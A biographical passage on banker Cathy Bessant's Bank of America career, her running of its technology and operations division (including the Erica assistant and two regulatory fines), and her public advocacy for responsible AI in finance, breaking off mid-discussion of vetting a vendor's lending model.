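# Cathy Bessant: career at Bank of America, later posts and public role on AI in finance

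## Education and banking career to 2010

Catherine P. (Cathy) Bessant, born in 1960, is an American banker who spent most of her career at Bank of America and companies that merged into it. From 2010 to 2021 she led Global Technology and Operations, which ran the bank's computer systems, processing and information security. In that role she became a well-known speaker on the responsible use of artificial intelligence in finance. Her degree was in business administration, and before 2010 she had worked in lending, community investment, marketing and services for companies.

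Her main posts were:

- 1982 to about 1987: commercial lender, InterFirst Bank Dallas
- about 1987 to 1989: vice president, First Union National Bank
- 1989 to 1998: head of community reinvestment at the company that became NationsBank
- 1998 to 2000: president of community development banking at the newly merged Bank of America, by 2000 with consumer real estate as well
- 2000 to 2001: president, Florida
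- 2001 to 2006: chief marketing officer
- 2006 to 2009: president, Global Treasury Services, later Global Product Solutions
- August 2009 to early 2010: president, Global Corporate Banking
- 2010 to 2021: head of Global Technology and Operations
- 2021 to 2023: vice chair, global strategy, in Paris
- from January 2024: president and chief executive, Foundation For The Carolinas, a charity in Charlotte that manages many donors' funds
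- from June 2026: director of the bank Truist
- date unknown: national Small Business Segment executive

*Catherine Bessant*, Zurich Insurance Group's board member profile, dates her move to global strategy to October 2021. American Banker's *Most Powerful Women in Banking*, from 2022, gives the date as September. The date for Truist comes from *Catherine Bessant*, a page on the French investor site Zonebourse.

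Some of these titles can be misleading. A large bank consists of lines of business, which earn money from particular kinds of customer, and support functions such as technology, risk control and marketing, which serve all the lines. A "president" at Bank of America may head one line, one group of products or one state, and is two levels below the chief executive. The bank groups its company clients by size. Its *Delivering responsible growth through eight lines of business* defines "business banking" as covering firms with yearly revenues of $5 million to $50 million and "commercial banking" as covering those with $50 million to $2 billion. Corporate banking deals with the largest companies.

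### Michigan and the first job

Bessant grew up in Jackson, Michigan, and went to the University of Michigan to study English, with a focus on Shakespeare. She expected to stay in Ann Arbor and teach, but gave up that plan because her father reminded her, a year before graduation, that she would be paying for graduate school herself, according to Malakian's *Bank of America's Catherine Bessant*, a 2011 profile for the trade magazine WatersTechnology. She switched to the university's business school and graduated with a Bachelor of Business Administration in 1982, according to Michigan Ross' *Catherine P. Bessant*. Her first employer paid her about $21,500 a year, well above what most English graduates could expect.

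The identity of that employer is unclear. Malakian writes that First National Bank in Dallas recruited her out of college and that she moved to Bank of America in 1982. American Banker also described a first job in banking and a later one at Bank of America in 1982. Bank of America's own biography of her says she joined in 1982 and mentions no earlier employer. Taken literally, these accounts are hard to believe, because she graduated in 1982 and a first job elsewhere could have lasted only months. The company then called Bank of America was also a California bank with no tie to her early employers.

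*NationsBank CRA Chief at Home in Spotlight*, an American Banker profile from about 1994, clears up most of the confusion. According to the profile, Bessant spent five years in commercial lending at InterFirst Bank Dallas and two as a vice president at First Union before she took charge of community reinvestment at NationsBank. First National Bank in Dallas is almost certainly InterFirst under its old name. The bank had only recently changed its name when she arrived. D Magazine, a Dallas monthly, ranked InterFirst eleventh among the nation's banks as of the third quarter of 1981.

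Bessant's job in Dallas counts as a job at Bank of America because of a series of mergers. InterFirst merged with its neighbor RepublicBank in 1987 to form First RepublicBank, which failed the next year in the Texas property slump. On July 29, 1988, regulators approved the sale of its banks to NCNB, the former North Carolina National Bank, of Charlotte (FDIC, *Regulators Announce Approval of Acquisition of Subsidiary Banks of First RepublicBank Corporation*, 1988). NCNB bought another southern bank, C&S/Sovran, in 1991 and renamed itself NationsBank. In 1998 NationsBank merged with BankAmerica, of California, and the combined firm kept the California company's name and the Charlotte headquarters.

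Bessant joined InterFirst in 1982, so the bank's date for her start is right only if service at a predecessor counts as service at Bank of America. Even then there is a gap, because she left for First Union before NCNB bought what remained of InterFirst, and she didn't join NCNB until 1989. In *The Unsinkable Cathy Bessant*, a 2019 profile, Crosman counted 37 years in banking, all but two of them at Bank of America, which matches a 1982 start and two years at First Union.

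Little is on record about Bessant's years in lending. Crosman writes that her early sales territory was in the Rust Belt and included Detroit during a slump in the car industry, and quotes her as saying she liked that it was "the territory nobody wanted." According to Crosman, this was when Bessant first joined the bank, which would mean InterFirst.

### Community reinvestment, 1989 to 2000

Bessant made her name in a job that grew out of a federal law, the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 (CRA). The act directs bank regulators to rate how well each bank meets the credit needs of the places where it takes deposits, including poorer neighborhoods, and to consider that rating when the bank applies to buy another. A bad rating could delay a takeover, which mattered to a company growing as fast as NationsBank.

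Bessant reported directly to the bank's president, Kenneth Lewis, and her staff grew from four when she started to 160 by about 1994. By then NationsBank had made eight acquisitions in seven states since 1991, and regulators rated five of its regional units "satisfactory" and four "outstanding." American Banker credited her efforts with helping that expansion, which is plausible, though most banks earn "satisfactory" and only the four "outstanding" ratings stand out. She was also trying to use computer modeling to find borrowers in areas the bank had not reached, a technique other parts of NationsBank already used for marketing.

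Much of Bessant's work was public argument. *Seeming 'bias' reflects regulations and reality, NationsBank Exec says*, an excerpt from her testimony to Congress in the early 1990s, responds to new federal data that seemed to show racial bias in mortgage lending. She argued that the obstacles were socioeconomic: credit history, collateral, and debt relative to income. She told the committee that an unacceptable credit history stopped Black applicants at her own bank twice as often as white applicants. She also complained that regulators made incompatible demands by asking for both strict credit standards and flexible lending to people who often could not meet them. Her argument explains why refusal rates would differ even if loan officers treated similar applicants equally, but it doesn't establish that they did or address where the differences in credit history and wealth came from.

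Bessant was readier than most bankers to defend the Community Reinvestment Act. At the Federal Reserve's *Public Meeting Regarding NationsBank and BankAmerica* (1998), a witness recalled sitting beside her before a hostile committee chair when Republicans in Congress were trying to weaken the law. The witness said NationsBank was the only national bank to support it publicly. The witness was there to praise the bank, but Jaret Seiberg, who had covered the debate as a reporter, remembered her similarly. He told American Banker years later that she was one of the few industry officials who saw the political and business opportunity in reinvestment.

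In mid-1998 Bessant's group at NationsBank had 260 employees, and American Banker's *NationsBank's CRA Chief Preparing for a Community Group Onslaught* reported that she was spending nearly all her time on community organizations that opposed the BankAmerica merger. NationsBank reported 14,954 mortgage loans to low- and moderate-income buyers in 1997, worth $786 million, or a little under $53,000 each. It had also exceeded a 1991 pledge to lend $10 billion over ten years. The groups wanted written commitments about where the money would go, but Bessant refused, saying that separate agreements with every group in every market were unworkable. Irvin Henderson, a past chairman of the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, thought her one of the more progressive people in the field but called the bank's commitments more public relations than substance. The lending totals don't settle that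 dispute because they don't show how many of the loans the bank would have made anyway.

The merger closed on September 30, 1998, and that autumn the new company made her president of its community development bank, which financed housing and small businesses in poorer areas. She was to oversee a ten-year, $350 billion commitment. American Banker's *Bessant from NationsBank Named B of A's Community Development Chief* reported that her appointment pushed aside Donald Mullane, who had run community development at the old BankAmerica, and that eight of the ten managers under her came from NationsBank. California activists feared that their state would become "a colony of North Carolina." She left the post less than two years into the ten-year pledge, so she deserves little credit or blame for its outcome. A later and friendlier account, PhilanthropyFOCUS's *Spotlight on* (2024), credits her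 with building a $5 billion community development lending and investment program.

PhilanthropyFOCUS also reports that she turned down President Clinton when he asked her to stand for confirmation to the Federal Reserve board. In 1998, American Banker reported speculation in Washington about such a nomination, so the story has some support from the time.

By mid-2000 her unit had added home lending to its community work and become consumer real estate and community development banking. The record has no results for its home lending.

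Bessant held the small-business post during or close to this period. Its title suggests national responsibility for the bank's business with small firms, but neither the bank's biography nor Zurich's gives a date or any results for it. Both list her posts out of order, so the lists don't show when she held it. Her other jobs run from 1989 to 2010 with almost no gap, so she may well have held this one alongside another.

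### Florida and marketing

In the summer of 2000 Bessant replaced Alex Sink as head of the bank's Florida operations. American Banker's *B of A Florida Ops Chief Announces Early Exit* put the bank's deposits there at $47 billion, or 23.5 percent of the market, compared with 16.6 percent for second-place First Union. But customers had been leaving since NationsBank bought the Florida bank Barnett, and Sink called the aftermath of that purchase "a disaster." One analyst, Richard Bove, blamed the company, saying it had paid too much for Barnett and then raised fees while losing staff.

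A three-year fall in the bank's Florida market share stopped while Bessant was in charge. She told Crosman that she liked the reputation this gave her for "fixing things." Some of the improvement may have begun before she arrived, though. Sink had pointed to a Gallup survey showing that customer satisfaction was already higher than before the 1998 merger, and Bessant was in Florida for well under two years.

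Crosman reports that Bessant was demoted for a year, but does not say when or from which job. Her boss told her that people loved her in community meetings but not inside the bank, and she concluded that she listened better outside it.

The bank named her chief marketing officer in November 2001, responsible for advertising, the brand and sponsorships. A month later, it also named her president of its North Carolina operations. The best-documented decision of that period is a 2005 review of the bank's $600 million advertising account, which moved the work from agencies owned by Interpublic to agencies owned by Omnicom. Adweek reported that she was a key decision-maker in the review. No public figure shows whether the change brought in customers. PhilanthropyFOCUS also credits her with making it possible for the golfer Annika Sörenstam to play in a men's PGA event. It calls Sörenstam the first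 woman to do so, but she was the first since Babe Zaharias in 1945.

### Treasury services and corporate banking

In 2006, probably early in the year, Bessant left marketing to run Global Treasury Services. The bank sells these services to companies' treasuries, the offices that manage their cash, so that they can collect money from customers, pay suppliers and staff, move funds between accounts and countries, and check their balances at any time.

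Malakian calls this part of her career her "first taste of technology." Unlike a loan, which is mainly a judgment about a borrower, a payment service is a computer system that the client uses every day, so improving the service means improving the system. In *Opportunities in Global Treasury Services* (2006), part of its annual report, Bank of America claimed 19 percent of US revenue in the business and first place worldwide, but a share abroad only one sixth as large. It planned to spend over several years on sales, "technology and platforms" and overseas expansion, with 92 percent of the investment having some international use. Clients were also moving from paper to electronic payments, and the bank wanted to dominate these as it did older products. Bessant was therefore responsible for large technology spending as a business head with revenue targets, some years before she ran the technology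 itself.

Tim Arnoult, Bessant's predecessor in treasury services, had been the bank's technology and operations executive until he changed jobs in 2004, according to Treasury & Risk's *New Treasury Head of BofA* (2004). Bessant would later make the reverse move, from treasury services to technology and operations.

She was still president of Global Treasury Services in June 2007, when the bank published *Bank of America Names Lewis Warren Jr. to Head Global Large Corporate* (2007). By September 2008 she had merged the unit with the bank's credit organization to form Global Product Solutions, which combined loans, payments, company cards, trade finance and foreign exchange. Global Finance's *TCM Guide* (2008) reported that it had more than $13 billion in revenue and 140,000 clients. The exact date of the merger is not on record.

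Her largest documented deal followed in June 2009. It was a joint venture with First Data, a company that processes card payments for shops. According to American Banker's *5 Cathy Bessant*, the bank contributed about 240,000 merchants, and First Data contributed about 140,000 along with the technology for loyalty programs, prepaid cards and mobile payments. Setting up the venture added a one-time accounting gain of about $3.8 billion before tax to the bank's second-quarter earnings, which is little indication of how well the business did afterward.

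In August 2009, Bank of America promoted Bessant to president of Global Corporate Banking as it reorganized its management after buying the investment bank Merrill Lynch. She now oversaw both the bankers who served large clients and the development of the products they sold. According to American Banker's *Bessant's Role Expands at Bank of America*, she reported to Tom Montag, a former Merrill executive who wanted the two groups to work more closely together. The unit had $6 billion in annual revenue and more than 10,000 corporate and financial clients, and it operated in 180 countries. She ran it for about six months. On February 17, 2010, Bank of America Merrill Lynch announced that Paul Donofrio would take over because Bessant had just become the bank's Global Technology and Operations executive.

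## Running technology and operations, 2010 to 2021

Brian Moynihan became chief executive of Bank of America at the start of 2010 and within weeks put Bessant in charge of its technology and operations. Bank Systems & Technology's *Moynihan Announces Revised BofA Management Team* lists her among the executives reporting directly to him. The choice surprised the industry because she had never run a technology department. According to Institutional Investor's *Tech 40* profile that year, she had mainly been a client of the group she now led.

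Bessant told Malakian in 2011, "I can't write code," and said she often designed data centers on the back of a napkin, to her team's horror. She argued that the hard problems in the job were business problems, such as deciding which of the bank's very large businesses should share a system and which needed their own. She thought running several of those businesses, with responsibility for their profits, had prepared her for that better than programming would have.

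Her argument is convincing for decisions such as which of four overlapping systems to keep. It is less convincing for keeping a system running while engineers replace it, because she had to rely on specialists for that. She accepted this, telling High (2013) in *Lessons From The Businesswoman With The Largest IT Job in Financial Services* that a skilled team was key to filling the gaps in her knowledge.

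### The division

The processing side of Global Technology and Operations included clearing checks and sending wires. An undated early profile, American Banker's *No. 6*, put the wire payments at more than $900 billion a day. Each line of business had its own chief information officer, who ran that business's technology and operations and reported to Bessant. The information officers for risk and finance also reported to her. She was responsible for infrastructure, information security and plans for keeping the bank open in an emergency. Bank Systems & Technology's *Bank of America Executive Places Importance on Risk Management*, an interview from about 2012, adds the bank's real estate and its dealings with suppliers to her responsibilities.

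Bessant recalled that when the bank combined technology with operations in 2010, "even our own people thought we were crazy" (High, 2017). The idea was not entirely new, since Tim Arnoult had earlier run both. She reasoned that automation makes processing cheaper and safer, and that technology is worth little if it doesn't work reliably for customers. The bank split the two again when she left in 2021 (Bank of America, 2021).

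Counts of her staff vary, partly because most include contractors. Malakian reported nearly 110,000 employees and contractors in 35 countries in 2011, and High nearly 100,000 in 2013. *This Fortune 500 bank's patents are cited by Apple, Google and Nike* (Clancy, 2015) gave more than 110,000, and *Bank of America's Cathy Bessant* (American Banker, 2017) gave nearly 100,000, both including contractors. Crosman and the bank's own biography later gave 95,000 "people," which may or may not include contractors, so the fall from 110,000 is not good evidence of job cuts.

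The budget figures are also hard to compare. Clancy reported that Bessant had persuaded Moynihan to spend $3 billion a year on new software, twice the level when she took over. That was about 17 percent of the information technology budget, which implies a total of nearly $18 billion. Crosman put the budget Bessant oversaw in 2019 at $14 billion, and Worth's *Will Tech Unify or Divide?*, a conference transcript from about the same time, gives $15 billion. The totals probably cover different things, though some of the difference may be real savings.

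By 2019 Bessant was also trying to move more of her staff into new kinds of work. Crosman reports that Bessant had set up an internal "university" with online courses in coding and bot design, and that she wanted internal candidates to fill 76 percent of the division's open jobs, up from 38 percent.

### Merging and replacing systems

Bank of America had often kept the computer systems of the banks it bought. Its newest large acquisition, Merrill Lynch, had invested steadily in its trading and wealth management technology for years, while Bank of America's technology staff had spent much of their time on mergers. Bessant therefore planned to move most of the bank's systems in those businesses onto Merrill's, the reverse of what a buyer usually does. According to Institutional Investor, the bank had largely finished unifying the operations of its many acquisitions, including the mortgage lender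 Countrywide, by 2013.

The consumer bank had an older version of the same problem, as branches in California and the Pacific Northwest still used different core systems, the software that records customers' accounts. Bessant's team moved them onto the system used in the rest of the country, finishing in May, probably of 2012, about 14 years after the merger with BankAmerica. California alone had 11 million customers. Bessant told Bank Systems & Technology that the change let the bank shut down many applications and thousands of daily batch runs, the scheduled jobs that process transactions in bulk.

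Customers felt some of the disruption. In March 2011 online banking was down for most of a day, and the bank blamed routine software updates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bank of America online banking down most of the day* (2011). That August a mainframe failure left some customers in the Los Angeles area unable to see their accounts. The bank said that the failure was not a hack and that customers could still get cash, according to the same paper's *Bank of America customers lose some account access after mainframe problem* (2011).

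The worst episode began on September 30, 2011, a day after the bank announced an unpopular $5 monthly fee for debit cards. Its website was intermittently slow or unavailable for six days, and for most of that time the bank would not explain why. David Owen, its head of online and mobile banking, then blamed heavy traffic during an upgrade. Reuters' *Bank of America blames online slowness on upgrade* reported that the bank was about halfway through a multi-year project to move customers to a new platform. In American Banker's *B of A: Upgrade Behind Site Slowness*, Tom Obermaier, who ran a company selling risk services to banks, called the trouble "shocking" because the bank had a strong reputation in technology. A spokeswoman said the bank would deal case by case with customers who had run up fees as a result.

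Bessant was also rebuilding the bank's data. After the financial crisis, regulators demanded far more information, and banks that kept the same facts in several systems struggled to give consistent answers. She told Malakian that the work was at an early stage and would take years, and that she wanted information to be "repeatable, reliable, timely, accurate and complete." She was still working on it in about 2016, when she told American Banker that where the bank had nine business-intelligence tools, she wanted two or three, but she gave no overall measure of progress.

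Around 2012 the bank aimed to retire old systems and halve its number of applications by 2014. WatersTechnology's *Witad Awards 2019 Write-Ups* (2019) credits Bessant's staff with retiring more than 18,000 applications, reducing expenses by 26 percent since 2013, and cutting data centers from 65 toward a target of 16 by the end of 2019. The article announced a lifetime achievement award for Bessant and gives no source for these figures, which probably came from the bank.

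Much of the saving came from a private cloud, a pool of computers that the bank owned and that many applications shared. Before, an application might have had its own servers, which sat idle much of the time. WatersTechnology's *AFTAs 2018* (2018) reports that a team of 200 was moving at least 3,000 operating systems a month to the private cloud, and sometimes more than 8,000. The bank estimated gross savings of $535 million for 2018.

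In October 2019, Moynihan told analysts that the bank had gone from 200,000 servers in 67 sites to 70,000 in 23, which left seven more sites to cut to meet its year-end target (Nguyen, 2019, *Bank of America's Cloud Expansion Could 'Save a Ton of Money'*). Business Insider reported that he estimated the saving at about $2 billion a year, or 40 percent of what the bank spent on this infrastructure, and that a $350 million charge in 2017 partly paid for the change. The 40 percent and the earlier 26 percent probably refer to different costs. The starting point is also uncertain, because the 2018 award article counted only 36 data centers before the project. All the accounts agree that the reduction was large, but they all seem to rely on the bank's own numbers.

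Bessant had once said the bank would never use a public cloud, in which a company such as Amazon rents out its computers. By 2017 she expected it to use one eventually, and in 2019 her team was checking suppliers' security and privacy. She told Crosman that renting would not yet save much money, because the bank would have to pay the supplier and still keep most of its own security controls.

### Security, Zelle and Erica

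Bessant was deliberately slow with new technology. In 2015 she told Clancy that the bank had no innovation labs because banking's margins were too thin to pay for ten ideas in the hope that one would work. She described banks as financial technology companies then, but a year later she told American Banker that they shouldn't see themselves that way, because a bank with 30 million online customers can't tolerate the failures that a start-up can. Her example was depositing checks by phone, which Bank of America launched later than some rivals, after longer testing. She said the service's error rate was half the industry's.

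Information security was also a priority for the bank, which expected to spend about $600 million on it in 2017, with a team of 2,200, according to American Banker. In 2016, Bessant had helped set up the Financial Systemic Analysis and Resilience Center, through which large banks and US government agencies share information about attacks as they happen. She argued that a bank can't prevent every attack on a shared network, because any member may be the weak point, so it has to get better at spotting intruders and limiting the damage.

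She also oversaw the addition of Zelle, a service for sending money between US bank accounts, to the bank's mobile app. Bank of America (2026) reports 25.7 million active Zelle users, who sent and received $164 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

The best-known product of her years in the job is Erica, a text and voice assistant in the same app. Hari Gopalkrishnan, an executive in her division, put together the team that developed it in early 2017, according to American Banker's *Bank of America's CTO champions a disciplined approach to AI*, and the bank launched it in June 2018. Customers had been phoning the bank for things the app could already do because they couldn't find them in its menus. Erica let them ask in ordinary language. In 2019 they used it mostly to find transactions, pay bills, transfer money, and look up routing numbers and credit scores. It also sent alerts about upcoming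 payments. By then 7.6 million people had used it to complete 55 million requests. To use it by voice, a customer had to log in, press the Erica button and press the microphone. Bessant said at the Worth conference that these steps were meant to protect customers, and that most people preferred to type.

Erica works differently from a generative chatbot such as ChatGPT. American Banker's *How Bank of America's Erica does the work of 11,000 people*, from January 2026, describes what happens when a customer asks to send a friend $20 for lunch:

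1. The software matches the request to one of about 700 prepared tasks, which the bank calls "intents." In this case it is a Zelle payment.
2. It finds the friend in the customer's contacts and fills in the amount, the account and a note.
3. It shows the customer the result to confirm.

A generative chatbot composes each reply as it goes, so it can handle questions nobody prepared for, but it can also make up an answer. Erica may misunderstand a request, but its answers come from the bank's records or from responses that staff have approved. Gopalkrishnan told American Banker that even a 2 percent rate of invented answers would be too high for a bank. Bank of America's *A Decade of AI Innovation* (2025) reports that more than 98 percent of Erica's users find what they need, which means fewer than 2 percent don't. Getting no answer is usually less harmful than getting a false one, though,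 so his caution is reasonable for questions about someone's money.

In October 2026 the bank said Erica had handled 3.8 billion interactions since launch and was helping more than 24.2 million clients. When the total passed 3 billion in 2025, the bank also reported that Erica had sent customers 1.7 billion unprompted "insights", so more than half of those interactions seem to have been notifications. The claim that Erica does the work of 11,000 people comes from a presentation to investors and is hard to check.

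The technology behind Erica has changed since Bessant left. In 2025 the bank built a second version of Erica's platform to work with newer models (Lazzaro, 2026, *Inside Bank of America's 'build once' AI strategy*). In July 2026 it announced that it had added generative AI to EricaAssist, which more than 18,000 employees use while helping clients (Bank of America, 2026). In American Banker's *'The data has to be perfect'*, Moynihan said he expects more autonomous AI agents to replace Erica someday.

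### House Bill 2 and workplace programs

In March 2016 North Carolina, the bank's home state, passed House Bill 2, which required transgender people to use the public bathrooms of their biological sex and overrode a Charlotte ordinance. On March 24 Bessant tweeted that she was proud of the bank's "progressive workplace policies" for LGBT employees. *Bank of America Joins Fight Against North Carolina Bathroom Law* (Darrow, 2016) reported that the bank took no formal position until the evening of March 29, when it signed an open letter calling for repeal. WFAE's *B of A Joins List Of Companies Calling For Repeal* (2016) reported that more than 80 companies had signed by the next day.

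WatersTechnology later called Bessant the bank's "figurehead" in its opposition to the law. Her tweet came five days before the bank signed, but it praised the bank's own policies and did not mention the law. The award article gives no other example of what she did.

According to Tapestry Networks' *Cathy Bessant*, Bessant was executive sponsor of the bank's LGBT pride board and led the creation of a program for allies. She later sponsored its disability advisory council. Her division asked technology suppliers whether they met at least the standards of the Americans with Disabilities Act, and she recalled at least two cases in which the bank dropped a supplier that would not answer.

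### Regulators' findings

Two regulatory cases concern automated systems the bank used while Bessant ran the division. In September 2016 Merrill Lynch agreed to pay $12.5 million over controls meant to stop mistaken trading orders. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) describes limits set so high that they were useless, including one of 5 million shares per order. Merrill disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. WatersTechnology's *BoA Merrill Lynch Handed $12.5 Million Fine by SEC over Mini-Flash Crashes* reports that Merrill accepted the penalty without admitting or denying the findings. Bessant's division provided the trading systems, but it is unclear who chose the limits.

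The other case did more direct harm to the public. During the pandemic the bank paid unemployment benefits for 12 states through prepaid cards, and fraud was a serious concern. When a cardholder reports an error, such as a payment they did not make, the bank has to investigate. According to CFPB's *Bank of America, N.A* (2022), the bank instead began to rely solely on an automated fraud filter. It used the filter from September 28, 2020 to June 8, 2021, according to the regulator's order (CFPB, 2022). The bank froze accounts automatically and gave people little help when there had been no fraud. In July 2022 the CFPB fined the bank $100 million, and the OCC, the national bank regulator, fined it another $125 million and ordered it to compensate customers (OCC, 2022).

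Both fines were against the bank and came after Bessant had moved to Paris. But the bank used the filter only while she was head of technology and operations, and more than two years after she had helped start a Harvard council on the responsible use of AI.

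## How she came to speak on AI in finance

Bessant was speaking publicly about responsible AI by June 2017, about ten months before the Harvard council existed. In High's interview that month, she called the technology "responsible automated intelligence" because she took "artificial" to mean fake. Her point was partly that people are responsible for the results, including when something goes wrong, because people write, oversee and manage the algorithms. She also thought the subject was less new than it sounded, since banks had used models to create credit scores for 25 years.

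That comparison has limits. Long experience with scorecards gives a bank the habit of checking its models, but it doesn't make machine-learning models easier to understand. A traditional scorecard adds up points for a modest number of facts about a borrower, so a loan officer can see which of them led to a rejection. A machine-learning model learns its rules from past cases and may combine hundreds of facts in ways its builders struggle to follow.

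In American Banker's 2017 profile, Bessant raised two worries that ran through most of what she said later. She feared that software could copy the biases of its makers and that automation could leave employees with nothing to do. Without retraining, she warned, "we run the risk of workforce decimation." On April 5, 2018, she discussed bias in lending software on an American Banker podcast, *What are the ethics of AI for bankers?*, and called for an ethical framework for building and using AI. Harvard announced the council five days later.

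### The Harvard council

The Council on the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence belonged to the Belfer Center, a research center on science and international affairs at Harvard's school of public policy. According to Belfer Center's *Harvard Kennedy School and Bank of America Announce The Council*, the bank was the founding donor and would support the work for an initial three years. Harvard's faculty, researchers and staff would set the research agenda and administer the rest. The announcement gave no amount for the gift. It listed four themes:

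- privacy: how to learn from large data sets without exposing the people in them
- rights, justice and equality: who must make sure that algorithms respect people's rights, and which groups AI helps or threatens
- transparency: how to build systems whose decisions people can explain
- workforce: how to use AI to assist workers rather than replace them, and how to retrain those it displaces

Bessant gave two accounts of where the idea came from. She told Crosman that she had been thinking about designers who build their own biases into software. At the conference that Worth transcribed, she said it came from a monthly call in which her 9,000 managers could question her anonymously. About two years earlier, they had begun asking what "workforce transformation" meant for them. The bank's research found that employees took "transform" to mean "transform me right out of a job," and she didn't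 think she had a credible answer. Both accounts may be true, but her statement in Harvard's announcement was mainly about retraining, which fits the second better.

Dan Schrag, a Harvard geologist who helped direct the Belfer Center's science and technology program, wanted a group from outside the technology industry. In *Kennedy School and Bank of America Create Council On Artificial Intelligence*, a report in Harvard's student newspaper, he said earlier efforts had mostly stayed within that industry. Service companies and manufacturers also used AI, and he hoped the council would "figure out the rules of the road."

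The first meeting, in November 2018, brought together 30 people from business, universities, civil society and federal, state and city government. According to the Belfer Center, they worked through a case about using machine learning to hire people. Bank of America had a direct interest in the subject. Earlier that year Caroline Arnold, who ran the bank's technology for human resources, had described how such a model might go wrong, in remarks that PaymentsJournal reprinted. If most past managers were men who played golf, the model might link golf with success at the company and favor more men who played it. Arnold thought the same techniques could reduce bias if the model ignored such clues. That helps, but removing one clue is seldom enough, because a college or a club membership can carry much the same information as golf.

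The participants accepted that these tools might offer competitive advantages too strong for companies to pass up, but they worried that hasty use would erode public confidence. Bessant left with "pages of notes," according to American Banker's *BofA's Bessant on responsible AI, cyberattacks and data encryption*. By 2019 the group had also watched a demonstration of bias in facial recognition. Bessant told Crosman afterward that such software failed to recognize her when she changed her glasses and was less likely to recognize people with darker skin.

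Harvard had promised research and best practices, but the council doesn't seem to have published a report or guidelines of its own. It outlasted the three years of the original gift. The Belfer Center's annual report for 2021 lists it as active, with events planned for the following spring. That winter it took on Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician known for her book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, as a partner and fellow. It is unclear whether the bank was still paying by then, or what became of the council after 2022.

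The evidence doesn't settle whether the bank's money compromised the council. Harvard controlled the agenda, several of the themes were awkward for a large lender, and O'Neil, whose book attacks the way companies use algorithms, was an unlikely choice for pleasing corporate donors. But the donor's technology chief sat on the council, and its first case was about hiring rather than lending, where the bank had more at stake. None of this shows that the bank steered the discussion, but without published work, outsiders can't check which questions the members avoided.

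The bank certainly gained in reputation. Arizent's *American Banker Honors the Most Powerful Women in Banking and Finance* (2018) listed the council among Bessant's achievements that September, two months before it first met.

Bank of America's biography of her adds that the council "was launched with" both Harvard and the Centre for Digital Transformation at the Indian Institute of Management. That can't be right as written, because the institute, in Ahmedabad, launched the center with the bank on August 26, 2021, more than three years after Harvard's announcement, according to IIM Ahmedabad (2021). IIM Ahmedabad's *Fourth Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) also dates the center to 2021. The center had a separate Council on Responsible Digital Transformation, whose members included Nandan Nilekani, chairman of the Indian technology company Infosys.

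The biography probably combines two separate projects. Bessant was closely involved in both, as she co-chaired the Indian center's advisory committee with Pankaj Setia, a professor there. The center's stated aim of addressing "pressing moral, legal, and ethical questions" repeats a phrase from her statement about the Harvard council, so the bank may have used the earlier project as a model.

### The White House summit and the question of a federal post

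On May 10, 2018, a month after Harvard's announcement, Bessant took part in a White House summit on AI for American industry. WatersTechnology reports that the council led to her invitation. The council may have helped, but Bank of America would have been an obvious guest without it. Many other large companies attended, including JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard and General Electric, and Bessant was the bank's technology chief.

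*Summary of the 2018 White House Summit on AI for American Industry* (White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, 2018) describes a one-day meeting at which more than 100 officials, academics and executives discussed research, workers, regulation and particular industries, including finance, in small groups. Its takeaways don't attribute views to individual executives. The White House and Bessant agreed on retraining but were further apart on caution. Michael Kratsios, the president's deputy assistant for technology policy, told the guests that the administration was "not in the business of conquering imaginary beasts" and wanted to remove barriers to innovation. Bessant was telling audiences that same year that approval procedures were worth having.

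Kratsios also announced a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence at the summit to coordinate federal work on AI. Its members were the government's most senior research officials, including the directors of the National Science Foundation and of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Bessant attended the summit but was not on the committee. It was not open to executives, though the headline of Vanian (2018), *White House to Create Artificial Intelligence Task Force*, might suggest otherwise.

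No primary source shows that Bessant was ever a member of the National AI Advisory Committee, a later body that included people from outside government. Brookings (2023) introduced two such members at a public event, Susan Gonzales of the nonprofit AIandYou and Reggie Townsend of the software company SAS. Bessant's biographies are also evidence against her membership. Disability:IN's *Conference Chair*, from 2019, lists even her place on a planning committee for a Charlotte street but no federal advisory post, and the bank's biography from her years in Paris doesn't list one either. Her only documented federal role in AI is therefore attendance at one meeting.

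### Governance and failing fast

Bessant made her fullest case for model governance (a bank's rules for testing, approving and monitoring its models) at the 2018 AI Summit, a trade conference in Manhattan. Markets Media's *Responsible AI is Not a Vice* reported her remarks. She said most of the financial start-ups that worked with the bank found its approvals bureaucratic, but "What appears to be a bureaucracy, I would call good governance." She said the bank needed to know what data a model used and where the data and the model came from. She didn't explain how to tell a useful check from a pointless one.

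She also defended her slow approach to new products. She told the same audience that if the bank followed the start-up motto "fail fast and fail often," its stockholders "would flip out and so would our regulators." Digiday's *'AI isn't just technology, it's good judgment'*, apparently from 2017, gives customers' trust as her reason. At the conference that Worth transcribed, she said her team liked to propose learning "once we're in production," meaning after customers start using a product, and that her answer was "Absolutely not."

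This is a sensible rule against carelessness for a company that holds people's money. But a bank can't follow it literally, because real customers do things that test customers don't, and a model that predicted defaults well last year may do badly after a recession starts. A bank has to learn from live use, and it can limit the harm by starting with few customers, watching the results and keeping the old system ready.

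Bessant took the same message to other audiences. She told a banking conference in Austin that the question was "what should AI do" rather than what it can do, according to American Banker's *Banks grapple with the human side of technological advancement*. On May 2, 2019, she and Schrag discussed the council on Charlotte public radio, in a program that WFAE (2019) described as covering privacy, transparency and changes to work. In 2020 she said the most fundamental thing wrong with AI was "that we make it a mystery," Banking Dive later reported.

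Her busiest week of speaking on AI was probably in Davos in January 2019. Crosman reports that she gave seven talks on responsible AI there and, with Dean Athanasia, the bank's head of consumer banking, hosted a private dinner on the subject for 20 guests. Crosman doesn't name the talks, which may have included company events as well as sessions on the World Economic Forum's official program. Companies hold their own events in Davos while the forum meets. TD (2019), a Canadian bank, described one that the consulting firm Deloitte hosted that week, a panel on AI in finance that did not include Bessant.

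### A lending model bought from a vendor

Bessant's most specific demand was to understand the models the bank bought as well as those it built. "I cannot just buy a model and use its outcome," she said at the AI Summit. Vendors often resist this because they are selling the model's workings.

Suppose a vendor offers the bank a model that scores applicants for small loans from 0 to 100, and the bank plans to lend to anyone who scores 60 or more. The vendor won't disclose how the model weighs the facts about each applicant. A woman with a steady job scores 55. US law generally entitles her to the main reasons for a refusal, at least if she asks, and a low score from a secret formula is not a reason. The bank can still learn a good deal from outside:

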